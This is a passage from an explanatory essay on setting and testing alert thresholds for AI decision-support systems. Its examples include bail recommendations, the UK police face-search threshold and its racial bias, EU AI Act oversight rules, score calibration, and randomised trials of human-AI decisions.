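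A language model often expresses its confidence in words such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". These words are also a form of coarsening, but they have no defined cutoffs. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%, and the model may not use the word consistently. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their three levels as probabilities, so their finding that three levels work about as well as the exact score may not apply to labels such as "likely true".

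Fluent text may also make mistakes harder to reject. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right only 24.6% of the time without help. Those who saw the AI's prediction with an explanation written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of its correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. Those who saw a probability instead agreed with 75.8% of the correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of the errors. Overall accuracy was highest with the probability, at 60.5%, but it was nearly as high with the other AI displays, and the difference may be due to chance. Because the explanations gave reasons as well as a level of confidence, this is only indirect evidence about words like "probably". It fits the finding by Chanda and colleagues that doctors gave up correct answers more often when a citation seemed to support the assistant's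 wrong one.

People also misread numbers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating a model's scores was not enough to bring non-experts' decisions closer to its predictions. Further adjusting the displayed scores, using a theory of how people typically misjudge probabilities, helped, although people didn't report trusting the model more.

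This adjustment has a serious drawback: the screen no longer shows the model's real estimate. An operator who reads probabilities correctly will be misled, and one who discovers the adjustment may stop believing any of the figures. A message such as "above 50%" leaves out detail but does not misstate the estimate.

### Information or instruction?

A score such as "this defendant has a 20% chance of rearrest" is an estimate, while a recommendation such as "release this defendant" adds a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A recommendation can therefore change decisions even when it gives the operator no new information about the case.

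Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two effects in Kentucky bail decisions. Judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing a court date. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail, but only for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The predictions stayed the same, so if judges had used the recommendation only as information about the defendant, their decisions should not have changed.

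Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 10 to 15 percentage points relative to those for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it, before and after the change, and found a similar relative increase.

Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. They could share it with the legislature that introduced the recommendation, whereas they would face more blame if they had gone against it. The data fit this explanation but can't show what judges were thinking. Some may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or just found it easier to follow.

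Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The recommendation therefore widened a racial gap, even though it was the same for defendants with the same score.

The specialists in the loan experiment may have taken the message partly as an instruction, since it began with "yes" or "no". But they also treated it partly as evidence. They approved a larger share of the applicants who got a "yes" when the cutoff was 70% than when it was 30%, as they should if a stricter cutoff makes a "yes" more convincing.

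Following a recommendation can protect people from blame. That can improve decisions if fear of blame had made them too cautious, but it also protects those who follow bad recommendations. A recommendation can also make a false alarm harder to dismiss. Once software has recommended treatment, a doctor who decides against it will have more to explain if the patient gets worse, even if the decision was right. A hospital that wants its doctors to reject false alarms could show them the risk without a recommendation, or make clear that they won't be blamed for rejecting a recommendation with good reason.

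## Who should set the threshold, and how can the setting be tested?

The vendor that made the system, the organisation that uses it or the operator who answers its alerts can set the threshold. The vendor knows the system and has seen it run at many sites. The organisation knows how many staff it has and can find out how common the condition is among its cases. The operator knows the circumstances of each alert, such as the weather or the patient's age. The choice may still get little attention. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argues that algorithmic decision support depends on a long series of human decisions that mostly go unspecified.

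Vendors' settings often work badly outside the setting they were chosen for. This happened with HIV tests whose thresholds were set for blood banks, and with the Epic sepsis model, for which different hospitals needed very different thresholds. A vendor may also prefer a threshold that flags more cases, because customers can blame the vendor for a missed case but have to deal with false alarms themselves.

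### Can operators set their own thresholds?

Operators can react to conditions that an organisation would notice too late or not at all. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues give the example of a cook who wants a less sensitive smoke alarm while making a stir-fry. In a children's intensive care unit, a single heart-rate limit would cause needless alarms, because smaller children's hearts normally beat faster.

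But people do not adjust thresholds very well. Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. They still performed nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, possibly because small errors near the best setting do little harm, as in the worked case.

Botzer and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 72 engineering students in a simulated factory. A red or green light was the only clue to whether a product was faulty, and participants chose how much evidence it took to turn the light red. They knew whether 15% or 85% of the products were faulty, and which of the two errors was 2.4 times as costly. For each threshold they considered, one group also saw the predictive values, which are the chances that a red light and a green light would be right.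 A second group saw the hit rate and the correct rejection rate instead, and a third saw neither.

The table compares the average shift in the threshold with the ideal shift, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| What participants saw | Shift when the base rate changed | Shift when the costs changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive values | About the ideal amount | About a tenth of the ideal |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | About a third of the ideal | Just over two fifths of the ideal |

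Participants moved the threshold in the right direction on average, but usually not far enough. Those who saw predictive values lost the fewest points, 8.7 per product, while those who saw neither set of figures lost 11.8. A rough calculation from the reported rates suggests that participants would have lost about 5 with the best settings.

Participants often said they had aimed for about 95% on one of the displayed figures and about 85% on another, which explains why they neglected the costs. The manager in the worked case similarly asked for a hit rate of 95%. All the participants had taken statistics courses, where 95% is a common standard, so other people might choose a different number.

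Practice may not teach users to choose good thresholds. According to Meyer and Sheridan's *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017), users struggle to work out the right setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and to collect the information they would need. In the worked case, an operator sees 72 false alarms for every 1,000 cases but may never hear about the 6 misses. Estimating the hit rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 real cases, and finding that many would require learning the outcomes of about 16,000 cases, including those that nobody flagged.

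An organisation can do that more easily than an operator can, so it should usually set the threshold. It can still let operators choose between a few tested settings for conditions they can recognise, such as a patient's age group. Letting people pick whichever setting they like is a poor substitute, because the spell-checker users in Gadala and colleagues' study did not reliably prefer the setting that suited them.

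### The police face-search threshold

An organisation has the information to set a threshold, but it may listen more to some of the people affected than to others. UK police can compare a face from a doorbell camera or phone video with about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey reported this from NPCC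 documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025).

Official tests confirm that the threshold has a large effect on the bias. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of thousands of searches against about 180,000 photographs. The table shows how often the software returned somebody when the person being searched for was not in the database.

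| Person in the search image | Wrong match at a threshold of 0.8 | Wrong match at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% | 0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0% |

The stricter setting missed more people who were in the database. With no threshold, the software's top match was the right person in 99.9% of searches, compared with 91.9% with a threshold of 0.9.

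The Home Office's summary leaves out that the NPCC raised the threshold and then lowered it again. It reports that, at the setting police were using, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of test searches when that person was in the database, so the threshold must have been below 0.9. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists what it was.

Whether the reversal was justified depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which we can't tell from the published figures. The number of searches with a possible match fell by three quarters, while in the laboratory even a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of the true matches. Most of the lost leads may have been wrong, or images from real crimes, which are often blurred, may produce much lower scores than the good photographs in the test, so that the higher threshold discarded many true matches. The National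 Physical Laboratory warns that the threshold may need tuning because image quality varies. Checking a sample of the lost leads would have helped to settle the question.

The choice is also a policy decision, because the two errors harm different people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can turn an innocent person whose photograph is in the database into a suspect. The complaints that led to the reversal came from police forces, which are most directly affected by missed matches. The UK's data protection regulator could not speak for people at risk of false matches, because it did not yet know about the bias. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said that it had learned of the bias only the week before. The Home Office had received the first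 findings in March 2024.

According to a minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Police* (2026), a chief constable sets one threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, balancing "the equitability of facial searching" against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on the threshold. This arrangement provides the clear responsibility that Kenwood lacked, but it leaves a decision about fairness to one of the interested parties.

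The main defence of a lenient threshold is that a trained user and an investigator must both look at every possible match and find other evidence before acting. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a police inspectorate report in November 2026 found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on matches too heavily. A better algorithm would ease the conflict more than any threshold could. The Home Office has bought a new one that, at some settings, showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

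### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not bind UK police, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this two-person rule.

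The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, the oversight duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should check the current text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

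Article 14 does not prescribe a threshold or require evidence that the person and the system decide better together than either does alone. A hospital could appoint a well-trained reviewer with the power to overrule the software and still not know whether that reviewer catches the software's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They distinguish correcting single outputs from monitoring the whole system over time and recalibrating it when necessary. Setting the threshold is part of the second task, which requires evidence from many cases.

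### State the costs and calibrate the scores

The first step in gathering that evidence is to agree on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The people who decide this should include some who would be harmed by each kind of error. They don't need to agree exactly. If a miss in the worked case were 10 or 40 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20, keeping the threshold for 20 would cause only about 9% more harm than the best setting.

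The next step is to turn the system's scores into probabilities that are accurate where the system is used. Raw scores aren't always probabilities. Some live police face-recognition systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a match.

*Platt scaling* does the conversion by fitting an S-shaped curve to local cases whose outcomes are known:

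probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*))

A computer finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most likely. In the worked case, *a* = 2 and *b* = −5.9, which convert the threshold score of 1.45 to the earlier figure of 4.8%. If the base rate fell to 0.2%, *a* would stay the same and *b* would drop to −8.2. If a worn sensor doubled the spread of the readings, *a* would drop to 0.5. Refitting the curve can therefore correct for a change and also show what changed.

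*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose that 2%, 6%, 4% and 15% of cases are real in four equally large groups, in order of rising score. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 5%. It repeats this until no group has a lower share than the one before it. This can fit unusual patterns that Platt scaling would miss because it assumes an S shape. But isotonic regression needs more data, because with few cases it follows chance variations. At a base rate of 2%, only about 20 of a thousand cases are real.

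Both methods need cases that the system did not learn from, and neither makes the system better at telling real cases from harmless ones. The result is also worth checking separately for different groups of people. In the face-search test, a score above 0.8 was much weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white person, and one curve fitted to everybody would have hidden that difference.

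### Run the system silently

The organisation can then run the system on live cases without showing its output to the people who decide. A silent run reveals how many alerts would arrive on a busy night, how often data are missing and how many of the flagged cases staff already find by themselves. Nobody's decisions change, so the outcomes are also a fair test of the scores. (Somebody outside the team should still have a way to step in if the system flags an obvious emergency that staff have missed.)

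The main risk at this stage is that the organisation learns the outcomes of only some cases. Suppose a bank investigates only the payments that worry its analysts. If the software flags a fraud that the analysts missed, nobody investigates it, and the bank records the payment as legitimate. The software's most useful alerts are then counted as false alarms. The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the other cases too. When the problem being looked for is rare, the sample should include more of the high-scoring cases, and the analysis should correct for that.

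### Measure what operators do with the output

A silent run can't show how people will respond. To find out, the organisation can give operators past cases with known outcomes, show them the system's output, and record what they decide at several scores. This is how Agarwal and colleagues measured V(*x*), the chance of a correct decision at each score. If missing a real case and acting on a harmless one aren't equally serious, the test needs to measure how often operators act on real cases and how often they act on harmless ones at each score.

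The worked case shows why it is a mistake to test a setting by how often operators agree with the system, even though agreement can be measured without outcome data.

| Operator | Agrees with the machine | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the machine | 84% of cases | 263 |
| Weighs its alerts ideally | 95% | 155 |
| Copies it every time | 100% | 188.5 |

Training that raised agreement from 95% to 100% would look like progress but make the decisions worse. Agreement is high in all three rows because most cases are harmless and nobody flags them.

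The organisation can use the operators' two response rates and the score distribution from the silent run to calculate the expected total cost at each threshold. It should choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost, not the one at which the machine alone is most accurate. These costs are still predictions, and operators may be more careful in a test than on a busy shift. A test set also usually contains a much higher proportion of real cases than ordinary work does. The organisation should therefore compare the two or three most promising settings in a live trial.

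### A randomised trial with a judge

A live trial should assign the settings at random, because otherwise a change in the cases could be mistaken for an effect of the setting. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared advice with no advice rather than one threshold with another. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and another formula turns the predictions into a recommendation. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation, and the interim data cover 1,891 cases.

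Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often. But it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong, so a trial that measured only agreement would have given a misleadingly good result.

The errors were hard to measure because a judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble after a simple release. The number of needless bail decisions is therefore unknown, with or without the recommendation.

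Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Because chance formed the groups, about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 550 of those who would stay out of trouble in the group without the advice, and 570 in the group with it, the advice must have prevented about 20 needless bail decisions. We can work this out without knowing how many needless decisions remain in either group.

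The method can't give an exact result for the algorithm deciding alone, because that never happened in the trial. When the algorithm recommended release and the judge required bail, the outcome is missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even this range showed that the algorithm was too harsh, because it would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly better if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who goes on to commit a crime. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and no ratio the researchers tried clearly favoured the algorithm. Llama 3, a language model that received the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

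These findings concern one judge, one county and one way of turning scores into recommendations. Since the algorithm's main fault was that it was too harsh, a stricter standard for recommending bail might have made its advice more useful. A trial that randomised between two standards could have tested that.

### When the trial changes the operator

The Dane County analysis assumes that the advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who sees a recommendation in only half of the cases may ignore it to stay consistent, but might follow it if it were always there. A judge might also respond less as high-risk warnings become more common, or as the system's mistakes accumulate.

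This can distort a trial. Suppose the system recommends bail 20 percentage points more often than a judge would, and each judge in the trial sees its advice in half of their cases.

| How the judge changes | Chance of following the advice in the trial | Effect in the trial | Chance of following it when it is always shown | Effect when it is always shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows advice more as it becomes familiar | 50% | 10 points | 70% | 14 points |
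| Follows advice less as warnings pile up | 40% | 8 points | 30% | 6 points |

The trial underestimates the effect in the first row and overestimates it in the second. Raji and Liu derived both results from mathematical models and explored them in simulations based on the Dane County data. They did not observe judges changing in these ways. An earlier analysis of the trial found no significant sign that one case affected the next, but Raji and Liu reply that it could not have detected the problem, because it shuffled the order of the cases without changing the judge's overall exposure to the advice.

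They propose randomising by decision maker as well as by case, so that some people always see the advice and others never do. This matters even more when comparing thresholds, because a nurse whose alerts came from a mixture of strict and lenient settings couldn't tell how much any alert meant, or develop the habits that either setting would produce in ordinary use. It is better to give each ward one setting at a time, tell the staff what it is, and switch the wards over in random order. The first few weeks after each switch should not count, because people are still adjusting.

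Assigning settings by ward requires a larger trial, because patients on the same ward resemble each other. Even without that problem, telling a hit rate of 75% from one of 80% takes roughly 1,100 patients with the condition per setting. For a rare condition that affects 2% of patients, comparing two settings takes about 110,000 patients in all. A small hospital can't do this alone, but it can pool results with other hospitals and use a short trial to rule out serious problems, such as staff ignoring most of the alerts.

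### What to watch, and when to change the setting

A setting that passes its trial can still go wrong later, so the organisation needs to keep measuring. Each measure is easy to misread.

| Measure | What a change might mean | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits and misses | The detector or the cases have changed | Outcomes for a random sample of cases without an alert |
| Share of alerts that operators override | The alerts have improved, or people have stopped checking them | How many of the overrides were right |
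| Response time | People have become faster, or more careless | Whether quick decisions are wrong more often |
| Base rate | The threshold no longer suits the population | Whether the scores are still calibrated |

The organisation should decide before launch what would make it change the setting and who would make that decision. In the worked case, a sensible trigger would be the base rate doubling or halving. At that point, keeping the old threshold leads to losses about 9% higher than the best threshold would, and the gap grows quickly if the base rate moves further.

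A trigger can itself raise false alarms. With only 20 real cases a month, the measured hit rate could be 50% one month and 90% the next, even if the true rate is 71%. Someone who adjusted the threshold after every bad month would mostly be reacting to chance. A trigger based on hits should therefore require a few hundred real cases, unless a single failure is serious enough to stop the system immediately.

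Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a change also protects a setting from being changed in response to the first complaints. Before raising the face-search threshold, the NPCC could have announced that it would check a sample of the lost leads after three months, and lower the threshold again only if more than a stated share were correct. Forces might still have disliked the change, but the argument would have been about how many suspects they had lost.
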